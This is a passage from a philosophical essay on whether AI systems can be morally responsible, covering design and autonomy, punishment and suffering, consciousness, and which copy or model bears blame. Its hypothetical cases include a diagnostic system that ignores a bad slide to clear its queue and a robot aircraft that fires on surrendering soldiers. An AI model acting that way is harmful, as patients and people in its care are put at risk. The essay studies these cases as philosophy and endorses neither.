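People can also respond well to moral reasons in one part of life and badly in another, but we usually expect some connection between the two. Libert and colleagues found that a model's success in one scenario didn't predict its success in another. A hospital could therefore have good evidence that a system responds to moral reasons when it reads slides, and still not know how it would respond if a manager asked it to hide a mistake.

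## Whether a manufactured agent can own its actions

Suppose a manager asked the system to hide a mistake, and it refused because the patient had a right to know. Its builders would have trained it to care about that right, so perhaps they deserve the praise. The same doubt arises when the system does wrong. If its builders had rewarded it for getting through its queue quickly, and it later ignored a badly stained slide, the patient might wonder whether the haste was the system's own. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action belong to the agent, and a machine could meet their other conditions but fail this one.

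In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that robots, as products of engineering, would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires even if they had every capacity for moral agency. Most people who deny that machines can be responsible point instead to some capacity that machines lack, and engineers can reply that they will add it to the next model. Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without an operator, but philosophers usually use the word to mean self-government, which includes being able to reflect on one's values and keep or change them.

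Their earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), explains the argument step by step:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if the values behind it are authentically the agent's own.
2. A value is not authentic if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange things that way.
3. A robot needs some goal from the start, such as a score to maximise, or it would do nothing at all, not even learn. Engineers give it this goal, and it cannot get rid of it.
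4. The goal guides what the robot later learns and does, so the robot is not responsible for the actions that result.

On this view, learning doesn't make a machine's actions its own. Matthias worried that learning machines escape their makers' control, but a robot that surprises everyone may still be pursuing a goal it never chose. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such a robot with a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he grows uneasy, questions his whole life and becomes a peace activist. We can easily believe this of a man, but they ask whether we could even imagine it of a robot.

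### Why an agent's past might matter

The second step comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who compares two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants her to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they came to have their values.

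Views like Mele's are called historical accounts. On structural accounts, responsibility depends only on how an agent's mind is organised when it acts. Harry Frankfurt's is the best known. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, illustrates it with someone who wants both coffee and tea. She orders coffee freely if she wants to act on her desire for coffee and does, wherever that desire came from. Frankfurt accepts the consequence that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she then did.

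That is harder to accept when the new character is vicious. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes another of Mele's pairs. Chuck deliberately trained himself to be cruel without misgivings, and has killed a man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. The next day she plans and commits a murder. Many people judge Chuck responsible but not Sally. Frankfurt's account can't explain this judgment, because Sally endorses what she did as fully as Chuck endorses what he did.

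But the psychologists erased a character that Sally already had, which builders who start with an untrained network don't do. We therefore need a case in which someone designs an agent from the beginning.

### A designed man and a trained model

Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, that will grow into a man who brings it about. The man, Ernie, is sensible and self-controlled. When the time comes, he thinks over the action that would cause the event, judges it best and does it. In a second version of the story, Diana plans everything that Ernie will ever do. The table compares Ernie's life with the training of the lung system.

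| Stage | Ernie | The lung system |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Diana wants one event, or a whole life of chosen actions | The builders want accurate and quick reports on any slide |
| Foresight | She deduces exactly what he will do | They cannot deduce what it will do, so they test it and train it again |
| The making | She places every atom | They choose the data and rewards, and a training program sets the weights |
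| Growing up | She leaves him alone after conception | They stay in charge until training ends, and often afterwards |
| The act | He deliberates and acts on his own judgment | It weighs the bad slide against the queue and reports cancer |

The builders foresee far less than Diana does, which makes the system's conduct look less like theirs. But Ernie has thirty years in which nobody corrects him towards a target, and the system has no such period.

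Many historical accounts can't easily explain why Ernie wouldn't be responsible. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe a bypassing view on which Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists bypassed her capacity to assess and endorse her values. Diana couldn't bypass Ernie's capacities, because he didn't have any yet. Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an early passage in which Mele says that a devil could create an agent with compelled values. But *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) points out that Mele later wrote that compatibilists, who think we can be responsible even if earlier causes determine all our actions, should regard Ernie as responsible. The theory that Hakli and Mäkelä borrow therefore supports their position better for brainwashed agents than for designed ones.

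Training can resemble both. If a language model already had values and could assess them by the time it had learned to predict text, developers who then adjusted its behaviour would be doing to it what the psychologists did to Sally.

### How design differs from upbringing

Parents also shape their children's values, and we still hold the children responsible once they grow up. If design undermines responsibility when upbringing doesn't, the reason might be that designers intend the result. Robyn Repko Waller argues that an agent deserves less blame for an action when someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. Gudmunsen replies that manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. If Diana foresaw that implanting the zygote would also change what Ernie's mother valued and did twenty years later, she would have manipulated the mother too, even if she cared only about Ernie. John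 Martin Fischer adds that Ernie would be no more or less responsible if Diana had made him by accident. The builders' intentions matter more to whether the builders themselves may blame the system. If they rewarded it for speed, they would be in a poor position to blame it for haste, but the patient could still do so.

The precision of the shaping matters more. A parent can pass on a religion or a dislike of waste, but can't settle what the child will do on a given afternoon at forty. Developers can run the same test thousands of times and retrain the system until they like the results, though they still can't be sure what it will do with a new slide. Gudmunsen thinks that people indoctrinated by a cult from birth probably aren't responsible for much of what they do. If so, responsibility depends on how tightly others have fixed an agent's behaviour, and a loosely trained machine might have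 a stronger claim to own its actions than a child with a strict enough upbringing.

Developers can often restore an earlier version of a model or retrain the current one, whereas parents can't return a teenager to the character she had at six. The system that refused to hide the mistake stays honest only as long as its developers let it. If others can replace its values at any time, those values may not seem to be its own.

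A famous example from Frankfurt in 1969 counts against this. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something that Black wants him to do. Black would have forced him to do it if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise, but Jones never does, so Black doesn't intervene. Jones could not have acted differently, yet he seems responsible, because Black had no part in what happened. Such examples, known as Frankfurt cases, are still controversial, and some philosophers insist that Jones had an alternative if he could at least have shown the sign. But if Frankfurt is right, developers who could retrain a system and don't are like Black, and their unused power doesn't make its honesty any less its own. Frankfurt cases also answer the objection that a trained machine could not have done otherwise. They don't answer Hakli and Mäkelä's objection, which concerns training that did take place and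 shaped the action.

The mercenary had a chance to revise what others had installed in him, and this is the difference that best supports Hakli and Mäkelä. But even he couldn't revise everything. Gudmunsen notes that humans don't choose to crave sugar and salt, and nobody thinks this excuses someone who steals a cake. A goal that an agent can't get rid of seems to excuse the agent only if it leaves little choice about how to act. The goal "report accurately" would leave the lung system plenty of room to treat patients well or badly, but a fixed desire to clear the queue whatever the consequences would not.

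Hakli and Mäkelä's third step also fits some machines better than others. A robot that goes on learning by reinforcement keeps the same score to maximise, but a language model with fixed weights has only the values it acquired in training, and it can do little to change them. It may reconsider a value during a conversation, and perhaps save a note of its conclusion, but its weights stay the same. Any deeper revision usually comes from the company that made it.

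### Whether the argument would excuse everyone

Behdadi and Munthe report the common objection that if being designed rules out machines as responsible agents, the same reasoning rules out humans, who don't choose their genes or their first teachers. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they don't claim determination rules out responsibility. They say an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic universe if the *kind* of determination leaves it with authentic values. Gudmunsen thinks this misses the objection, since the critics can be compatibilists too. They want to know why engineering is the wrong kind of determination when genes and parents are the right kind.

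Cyr argues that no such difference can be decisive. If people ever act freely, there must be a first time, and they must then act from a character over which they had no control. If freedom required them to have controlled their character beforehand, it would also require them to have controlled the earlier character from which they did so, and so on back past their birth. Cyr concludes that acting from an unchosen character must be compatible with freedom, and that an AI with the right psychological structure could therefore be free even though programmers gave it its desires. He allows that Beth is less free than someone who has had years to work on her own character, much as a beginner at tennis has less control over her serve than an expert but still has some.

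Cyr takes the idea from a story by Greg Egan about a man called Mark, whose damaged brain can no longer feel pleasure. Doctors give him an implant based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes everything and everyone, so he has to choose his own tastes, and he worries that the choices aren't really his. He eventually decides that everyone has to make a life out of what their ancestors left them, and that 4,000 more contributors make little difference. A language model starts from a similar mixture, since it learns from the writing of a vast number of people. But Mark can adjust his preferences directly, so he resembles a machine that can rewrite itself more than one that can't.

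Derk Pereboom argues in the opposite direction, using four cases. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, and he decides to kill a man. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, a selfish community raises him to do so. In the fourth, ordinary causes determine that he becomes the same man and commits the same murder. Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no case differs relevantly from the one before it, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth either.

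A machine could have a history like any of Pereboom's first three cases. Researchers might strengthen a pattern inside a model in the middle of a task, train it towards a target, or let it pick up bad habits from human writing. Michael McKenna replies to Pereboom by starting with the ordinary case. An open-minded person shouldn't assume that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible, and if the steps between the cases really make no difference to responsibility, she should also keep an open mind about the Plum whose brain the scientists control. This reply is fair, but it gives us only a reason not to rule machines out, and doesn't show that any of them own what they do.

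Organisations raise the same problem, because people set them up for a purpose. Collins and de Haan (2024), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, say that defenders of historical accounts must choose between denying that groups can be responsible, abandoning historicism and revising it, and they would revise it. Hakli and Mäkelä prefer to deny that groups are responsible in their own right, since the members choose a group's purpose and keep control of it. Their position is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to accept for anyone who thinks that a company can deserve blame.

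Cyr's argument seems right about the first free action, but it doesn't follow that every later action is equally the agent's own. Most people become more responsible for their characters as they get older, because they have had more chances to examine them. A new machine with all the capacities of an adult would have had few such chances. It might deserve less blame than an adult for a fault that came from its training, and more if it kept the fault after it could have corrected it.

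### When the designer is the source

Gudmunsen tries to supply the difference Hakli and Mäkelä need. Following the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, Gudmunsen looks for the *causal source* of an action, which is the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. If you decide to go home, the source of your action is normally your decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. If a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent isn't autonomous, and can't be responsible, when the source of its action is something another agent did.

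Most people pass this test. Other people are the source of some of their habits and tastes but not of most of what they do, and no other agent chose the drives that evolution gave them. In Gudmunsen's view, present AI systems fail because designers who wanted them for another purpose would have made them act differently. An agent that evolved in an artificial environment might pass if its makers interfered little enough. Picking an agent's desires at random from a list probably wouldn't be enough, because somebody would still have chosen the desires on the list.

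De Marco and Cyr describe a woman as sweet as Sally whose values change in the same way because of an electromagnetic storm. Gudmunsen accepts that by this test she can be autonomous, but would not be if someone had arranged the storm. Yet she has lost her old character either way, and it is hard to see why she should be to blame for a murder just because nobody arranged the storm. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this problem because they hold that a value can be compelled without another agent compelling it.

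The test may also exclude less of what machines do than Gudmunsen thinks. The builders' purpose explains why the lung system looks for cancer, but not why it mistook one harmless type of cell for a malignant one, since builders with the same purpose and different slides would have made a system without that flaw. The coincidence in the slides seems a more likely source of the error than anything the builders intended. Gudmunsen could answer that the builders are still the source of most of the system's behaviour, so the system isn't responsible in general. In a later article, *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen is more hopeful, arguing that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows designed agents to be responsible, though some of the theories make such agents much harder to design.

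### Tracing a machine's rules back to people

If the machine doesn't own its actions, perhaps the people who made it do. Hew, in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, gives the example of a mousetrap, which follows the rule of snapping shut when something presses the trigger. Nobody would praise or blame the mousetrap for this. The people who designed, built and set it are responsible for what it does. Hew generalises by asking who or what supplied a system with its rules, who or what supplied *that*, and so on. If every chain ends, after a finite number of steps, with humans outside the system, then the system isn't a moral agent, and those humans hold all the responsibility for it. An adult in her right mind can still be a moral agent because she helps supply her own rules.

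Hew argues that humans ultimately supply the rules of every foreseeable machine. A program that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, but the part that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. Evolutionary programs breed their own solutions, but humans specify how the solutions breed and which survive. A neural network could in principle supply its own rules, but not if human training sets its weights. A system that supplied its own rules would have to rewrite the rules by which it rewrites them. Hew accepts that this may be possible. A model that redesigned its own training would come closer to it than the systems Hew discusses.

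The lung system's mistake about harmless cells is harder to trace. Nobody wrote the rule that such cells are malignant. The programmers supplied a method for finding patterns, and the slides contained a misleading pattern. The people who chose the slides supplied evidence, much as a school supplies textbooks, and we wouldn't usually say that a school wrote every false belief its pupils form. Hew would probably reply that the builders applied the training, so the rule is theirs. But then "supplied by humans" means only that humans started the process, which parents also do. To justify the exception for adults, Hew would need to explain when a child begins to supply her own rules, and Hew doesn't.

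Hew does consider a machine that builds other machines nobody can predict. Hew says that whoever switches it on is fully responsible for what it builds, because she chose to use it, and that adding more machines to the chain wouldn't reduce her responsibility. As with Köhler's armed robot, this is convincing if she was reckless, but not if she had taken due care. Hew argues that because the machine has no responsibility, the humans must have all of it. This assumes that someone is always responsible, which anyone who believes in responsibility gaps denies.

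### A dilemma for the closure claim

On a historical account, having all the capacities of a full moral agent, as Beth does, isn't enough to make the closure claim true. Even if the machine had control and knowledge when it acted, its past could still prevent its values from being its own.

Suppose that a machine doesn't own its actions because it was designed, and that the lung system ignored the badly stained slide because it cared too much about its queue. If the builders knew that their rewards would make it careless, they are to blame. But they would also have been to blame for the same carelessness in an ordinary program, so there was no gap for moral agency to close. If they took every reasonable care and nobody could have detected the preference as it emerged, they have an excuse. The machine has one too, since it didn't choose the training that made it careless. So even though the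 system, unlike an ordinary program, understands what it did to the patient, she has nobody to blame.

A defender of the closure claim could say that the builders' lack of control makes the preference the machine's own. That may work on Gudmunsen's account, where design undermines autonomy only if the designers' actions are the source of what the machine does, but it doesn't work on Hakli and Mäkelä's, where a preference that the machine can't shed is compelled whether or not anyone meant to put it there.

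The defender could also reject historical accounts and hold, with Frankfurt, that the carelessness belongs to the machine if the machine endorses it. Ownership would then be no obstacle, but a company could deliberately build a careless system that approved of its own carelessness, and the system would deserve blame for being what the company made it. The company would deserve blame too. A middle course is to let the machine examine and change its values until they are plausibly its own. Its builders would then have to give up some control over those values, and therefore some of their ability to prevent further harm.

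## Consciousness, suffering and punishment

Suppose the builders do give up that control, and the lung system's values become its own. It then ignores a badly stained slide, and the patient goes through months of unnecessary treatment. She can blame the system, but it is unclear what happens next, because nobody has a way to imprison software that it would mind. Sparrow thinks this is more than a practical difficulty. He argues that a machine we couldn't punish was never responsible.

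### Sparrow's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. To hold an agent morally responsible for a wrong is to hold that blame, and therefore punishment, would be appropriate.
2. Punishment can be appropriate only if we can at least imagine punishing the agent.
3. Nothing we do to an agent counts as punishment unless the agent can suffer from it.
4. The suffering must make moral claims on us, as human suffering does.
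5. No machine that exists or is in prospect can suffer in this way, so none can be responsible.

Under the second step, a murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty, because it would be appropriate to punish him if we caught him. Sparrow worries that we can't even say what would count as punishing a machine.

Sparrow considers several ways we might punish an autonomous weapon. If it earned wages and could spend them on projects of its own, we could dock its pay for a minor offence. For something worse, we could restrain it physically or through its program, or send electric shocks to the sensors that detect damage in combat. For a war crime, we could destroy it. Sparrow grants that all this might satisfy our desire for revenge, but he denies that it would be punishment, because it is hard to imagine the machine suffering as a result. He argues that a grieving relative who asks whether the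 machine has been punished will not be content to hear that its gears are grinding for lack of oil, or that it can't go online to play chess. If the machine had really suffered and we then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would feel that we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it compensation.

He also thinks that building such a machine would defeat the purpose of using robots. Armies want robots so that fewer of their soldiers die, but we would have to care about the death of such a robot as we do about a soldier's.

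The first step ties blame too closely to punishment. If a friend forgets to collect you from hospital, you may be right to blame her, but nobody thinks she should be punished. Sparrow could answer that your coldness towards her is a small punishment. But we also blame people our coldness can't affect. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, point out that an agent can be blameworthy for an action even if it ceased to exist immediately afterwards. This doesn't refute Sparrow, who needs to claim only that punishment would have been appropriate if the agent had survived. But it suggests that blame is a judgment about the agent as it was when it acted, and that what we could do to it later is a separate matter.

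The third step is more plausible for prison than for fines. A rich man may pay a speeding fine without noticing, but the court has still punished him, because it took money he could have used. If punishment requires only a setback to what an agent wants, docking the wages of a machine with its own projects would count as punishment. Sparrow would probably say that the rich man can at least suffer, whereas nothing is really a loss to the machine. The dispute is then about whether anything can be bad for a being that feels nothing, which philosophers have not settled.

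The mistake in the fourth step is to equate suffering with the signs of it. Sparrow requires machines to be able to express their inner states in ways that convince us those states are real. But a completely paralysed person can be in agony without showing it, and a language model can describe agony fluently because it learned from people who had felt it. We could therefore overlook a machine's suffering or sympathise with a machine that feels nothing.

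### Punishment without suffering

Whether punishment requires suffering also depends on why we punish. Retributivists hold that offenders deserve to suffer, so on their view a machine that cannot suffer cannot get what it deserves. Sparrow thinks that deterrence requires suffering too, though he allows that reform may not. He seems wrong about deterrence, because a threat works if the agent wants to avoid the penalty, even if the penalty would not hurt. A weapon that aims to complete its missions, for example, has a reason to avoid anything that would get it grounded.

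Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes the fullest case for punishing a machine that feels nothing. Cogley adapts Sparrow's example of a robot aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, and gives it a motive. Friendly troops had recently lost many men after accepting a surrender that turned out to be a trap, so the robot fires on soldiers waving white flags. It can't feel pain, because its builders left out the mechanisms that pain depends on. But it has what Cogley calls machine guilt, a state that represents the robot as having done wrong, records how serious the wrong was, and makes it revise its view of similar actions. Human guilt has the same functions, but it is painful.

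Cogley argues that useful military robots would need such a state. People are too unpredictable for fixed rules to handle, and even supermarket self-checkout machines need an attendant. A robot that works among people will therefore make mistakes and must be able to learn from their criticism.

According to Cogley, a robot like this would deserve blame. One function of blame is to judge an act wrong, and the robot can act wrongly. Another is to get the wrongdoer to admit the wrong, and the robot can do this and report that it is changing. Cogley thinks the usual reasons for punishment would apply too. If punishing people deters others, restores trust, expresses public condemnation and teaches the offender, punishing robots could have the same effects.

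Cogley concedes that treatment isn't strictly punishment unless it harms the offender, so he uses the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. A robot that learns without pain is an improvement if we hurt human offenders only because they can't learn without the pain of guilt, but if we hurt them because we enjoy it, we are at fault.

These two options leave out the retributivist, who may take no pleasure in an offender's suffering but thinks that justice requires it. Good effects are also a weak justification for punishing the guilty robot in particular, because punishing an innocent one might teach the others just as well. Cogley also admits that engineers could make a robot revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. We wouldn't need to punish such a robot to reform it, and destroying a robot can't reform it anyway.

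The theory that punishment expresses public condemnation holds up better, but it requires an offender that can understand the condemnation. Whether the offender suffers matters much less. Cogley mentions that medieval courts executed pigs for murder, though the pigs could not understand what they were being condemned for. Machine guilt is meant to give robots that understanding.

Even if Sparrow is right about punishment, a machine that understood moral reasons but couldn't suffer would lose only part of its accountability. The woman with the false diagnosis could still call the lung system careless, demand its reasons and, if the law had given it money, make it pay compensation. She could arguably also resent it, since it would understand the demand that resentment expresses. But she couldn't make it suffer for what it did. This leaves what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which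 people want to punish someone and find no suitable target. A careless report may not call for punishment, so the responsibility gap might still close fully in her case. A retributivist would say that the massacre of prisoners does call for punishment, and a machine that couldn't suffer would leave that gap open.

### Moral zombies

All this assumes that a machine without feelings could understand why an act was wrong. Véliz (2021) denies this in *Moral zombies*. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep or break promises and insult people, all without empathy or remorse. Véliz thinks that today's algorithms are limited moral zombies, since they make some of our decisions for us and feel nothing about them.

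Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing could not be responsible, because it could not act for moral reasons. For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to us, and nothing matters to such a being. It could keep a list of values with a number beside each without valuing any of them. If you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain and so doesn't know what you are complaining about. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like. A moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must know what pain and pleasure are like.

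Like Sparrow, Véliz would dismiss the punishment of robots as "mere staging", but for a different reason. Sparrow is concerned with what we could do to the machine after the crime, and Véliz with what it could have understood beforehand. Someone who had felt pain and then lost the capacity for it would still know what it is like to be hurt, so she could understand why hurting people is wrong even if nobody could make her suffer for doing it. Véliz's argument also threatens more of the closure claim than Sparrow's does. A machine that can't grasp moral reasons can't justify its conduct to the patient, so it wouldn't be answerable either, and little except liability would remain.

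Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a machine without experiences could have every capacity that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, and responding to and understanding moral reasons. The title refers to phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, but a philosophical zombie would have this too, since it requires only that information be available for reasoning, memory and action.

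Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions. But Semler points out that many modern followers of Hume hold the functionalist theory of desire, on which a desire needs no feeling. For example, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. Hume may be right that moral action requires more than belief, but it doesn't follow that it requires feeling.

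Véliz's argument is also most persuasive about wrongs that cause pain. Secretly miscounting votes may hurt nobody, and we need the idea of an equal say to see why it is wrong. Semler counts democracy and equality among the concepts that don't depend on experience. The lung system might fully understand that it owes every patient the same care, yet know only secondhand what a cancer diagnosis is like. That would be a serious but partial limitation, and people have similar limitations when they judge lives very unlike their own.

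Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, since they can be highly intelligent and still feel no guilt or sympathy. But psychopaths can feel pain and pleasure. They lack moral emotion, so their case can't show that moral agency requires sentience. Another argument is that algorithms follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and the exceptions would never end. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, also argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. The point about exceptions is convincing for handwritten rules. A trained model has no list of such rules, though its sensitivity to wording suggests that it too may be following a substitute.

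### Knowing who did it

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, who identify a different obstacle, find that a machine could in principle meet almost all the usual conditions for responsibility. It could detect that someone is drowning and call for help. It could have states that work as beliefs, predict the consequences of its actions and compare alternatives. They think a rule that assigns a moral value to each action in each situation would even be enough for it to represent actions as right or wrong, though Véliz would call that only a list of numbers.

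The condition that might exclude machines is awareness of an action as one's own. In their example, Marta believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose, but the light in her room hides the change, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." Suppose she believes the neighbour but doesn't realise that she is that Marta. She then knows that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is doing it, so she isn't responsible. She lacks a first-person representation, the kind of thought she would express with the word "I".

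For Marta this is an excuse, because she can usually think of herself in the right way. A machine that could never think of itself that way would be exempt. If the lung system read a notice that unit 14 misjudges slides from a certain laboratory, it might know everything about unit 14 and still not know that it *is* unit 14. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that giving the system a special name for itself wouldn't solve this, because it could know all the facts about the thing with that name without knowing that it was that thing.

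This requirement differs from a requirement that the machine be able to suffer. A being that feels no pain or pleasure could meet it if first-person thought doesn't depend on experience, and a simple animal might suffer without having the kind of self-awareness that responsibility requires. Philosophers disagree about whether first-person thought depends on consciousness. Some explain it through conscious experience, in which case a machine would need to be conscious to meet the requirement. Sebastián explains it through self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their own survival, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. A few philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation at all, which would remove the obstacle.

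The requirement seems right, since an agent can hardly apologise for something without knowing that it was the one who did it. But the requirement may be easier to meet than these theories suggest. When Marta realises that the neighbour means her, the most important change is that she turns round and goes home. If the lung system read the notice about unit 14 and began to recheck its own slides, some state inside it would be playing the same role as Marta's realisation. That wouldn't prove that the system had a self in any deeper sense, but responsibility may not require one.

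Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller are less convincing on moral understanding. They suggest that a machine that can hold an intelligible conversation, such as GPT-3, might also be able to take part in a moral one. But users could talk GPT-3 out of correct answers to simple arithmetic, so its fluency is weak evidence of understanding.

### What research on consciousness can settle

As of 2026, scientists have not agreed on a theory of consciousness or a test for it in machines. One approach is to list the features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared store of information that many parts of a system can use, and check which of them an AI system has. The result depends on which theory is used. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system processes information, which a computer could copy. Others tie it to living bodies, a possibility that Véliz takes seriously.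 Asking the system helps little, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people talk about their feelings.

Better research could show that a machine had no experiences. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises or Véliz's would then have to conclude that the machine couldn't be responsible for what it did, but Semler, who thinks that a moral agent doesn't need experiences, would not. Evidence that a machine was conscious would settle less, because a conscious machine might still be unable to suffer. As Semler notes, some experiences, such as seeing a square, feel neither good nor bad. Even a machine that could suffer might be unable to respond to moral reasons, as many animals are. Evidence of consciousness would bear more directly on whether we could wrong the machine than on whether we could blame it.

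### Companies and their members

The best reply to the claim that responsibility requires consciousness is that we already hold things responsible that aren't conscious. When a company hides the dangers of a drug, people blame the company as well as its managers, and courts fine it. Yet few people think the company has feelings. If a company can be responsible without them, perhaps a machine can too.

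Defenders of the demand can answer that companies have conscious members. Semler sets out this answer but chooses not to rely on the comparison with companies. The members matter to Véliz's argument because directors who close a factory can know what it is like to lose a job and can consider that when they decide. They matter to Sparrow's because a fine may hurt the owners and employees, including some who did nothing wrong. A machine has no members who could understand or suffer in these ways.

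But having conscious members isn't enough to make a company responsible if their consciousness plays no part in what it does. A company could replace its staff with software, one by one, until the only human left is a director who signs whatever the software puts in front of her. Her feelings make no difference to the company's decisions. If the company is still responsible for those decisions, her feelings can't be the reason. If it isn't, it must have lost its responsibility earlier, when people stopped doing the thinking. The comparison with companies doesn't prove that an unfeeling machine could be responsible, since a critic can say that the automated company isn't. But the critic would then have to explain how the staff's feelings contributed to the company's responsibility before it was automated.

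Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also mentions that we fine companies even though they are unlikely to show the right sort of response. He proposes looking at the ways we hold others responsible and asking which of them we could extend to machines. This approach starts from the practice of holding agents responsible, so we needn't first prove that the machine has the mind of a normal adult. For example, we might impose sanctions on a system, and it might behave better in response, though Tigard notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a machine more intelligent than we are.

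This could improve how people deal with today's systems, but it doesn't support the closure claim, because Tigard accepts that what he describes departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people. He also acknowledges the complaint that justifying a practice by its results doesn't fully explain our attitudes and may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. A sanction that improves the lung system would be worthwhile, but the patient could reasonably say that it had nothing to do with what the system deserved.

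### Victims who cannot make sense of a harm

The patient might also want to understand what happened to her. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (Rebera, 2024) argues that people make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn more, for instance when they learn that the person who caused it has an excuse. When an artificial agent causes the harm, victims may not know whether to keep their resentment or give it up. Rebera calls the resulting distress hermeneutic harm, and argues that it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

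*Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) defines hermeneutic harm as the pain of a prolonged inability to make sense of something in one's life. It adds to the original harm, as trauma may follow a mugging. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." Rebera and colleagues argue that when an agent harms us, we need to know its motives.

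A technical explanation may not be enough for the person affected by a machine's decision. In one of Rebera and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian on a crossing, calculates that stopping in time would probably cause a pile-up behind it, and hits him instead. He can know exactly why it did so and still be unable to accept that a machine weighed him against the traffic. In another, a bank refuses a loan to a small business owner. A manager who answers her questions with respect may help her come to terms with the decision in a way that the same facts in a computer file would not, even if she still thinks the bank's criteria are wrong. Rebera and colleagues think machines might one day imitate much of what the manager does, but suspect that the imitation would lack sincerity.

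A full moral agent would do better than an imitation, because it would have motives that the patient could understand, and she could forgive it or refuse to. If it understood what it had done but felt nothing, it could still give her its reasons, though she might wonder what its apology was worth. However, Rebera and colleagues say that a coherent account of events that fits people's view of the world can help them come to terms with what happened, and that its truth is of secondary importance. A machine that faked remorse well enough could therefore relieve the patient's distress without closing the responsibility gap, and a clinic that cared only about her distress would have no reason to pay for a full moral agent.

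## Which entity would be responsible: models, copies and groups of agents

Before the patient can forgive a machine or see it punished, she needs to know which entity wronged her. This is rarely a problem with a person, because the body that made the mistake is also the one that remembers it, apologises for it and can be punished for it. A deployed AI system may have no single part that fills all these roles.

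Suppose the lung system is a full moral agent built on a language model. Its maker trained one set of weights, which forty clinics use. Each morning the patient's clinic starts a new copy, which can read the notes that earlier copies left and order new slides. Every copy talks to patients as "Vera", a frank and careful character that the maker designed. In March, one copy ignored the badly stained slide to get through its queue, and the clinic shut that copy down the same evening. In June the maker replaced the weights with an improved version, and in July the patient learns that the slide was ignored.

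| Candidate | Did it act? | Could it answer in July? | What would a sanction reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March weights | Only through their copies | Only if the maker kept them, and they hold no memory of the slide | Every copy that runs on them, in any clinic |
| The copy that read the slide | Yes | No, it has ended | Nothing |
| The copy with its notes and tools | Yes | In part, if the notes mention the slide | A successor with the same notes and different weights |
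| Vera, the character | Disputed | A new copy could speak as Vera | The name and reputation that all the copies share |
| The whole deployment, including the clinic and the maker | Yes, through one of its parts | Yes, from its records and staff | Money and permission to operate |

### Which part acted

The weights are a poor candidate for blame over this report, because they do nothing until a computer runs them, and other copies with identical weights may have asked for new slides the same day. They are a better candidate if the patient's complaint is about the model's character. If training left a general tendency to hurry, every copy had it, and she could disapprove of the model as a whole.

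The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He describes this entity as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On this view, shutting down the March copy need not have ended it permanently. If the clinic kept a full record of the copy's work, someone could load the record and ask the copy why it ignored the slide.

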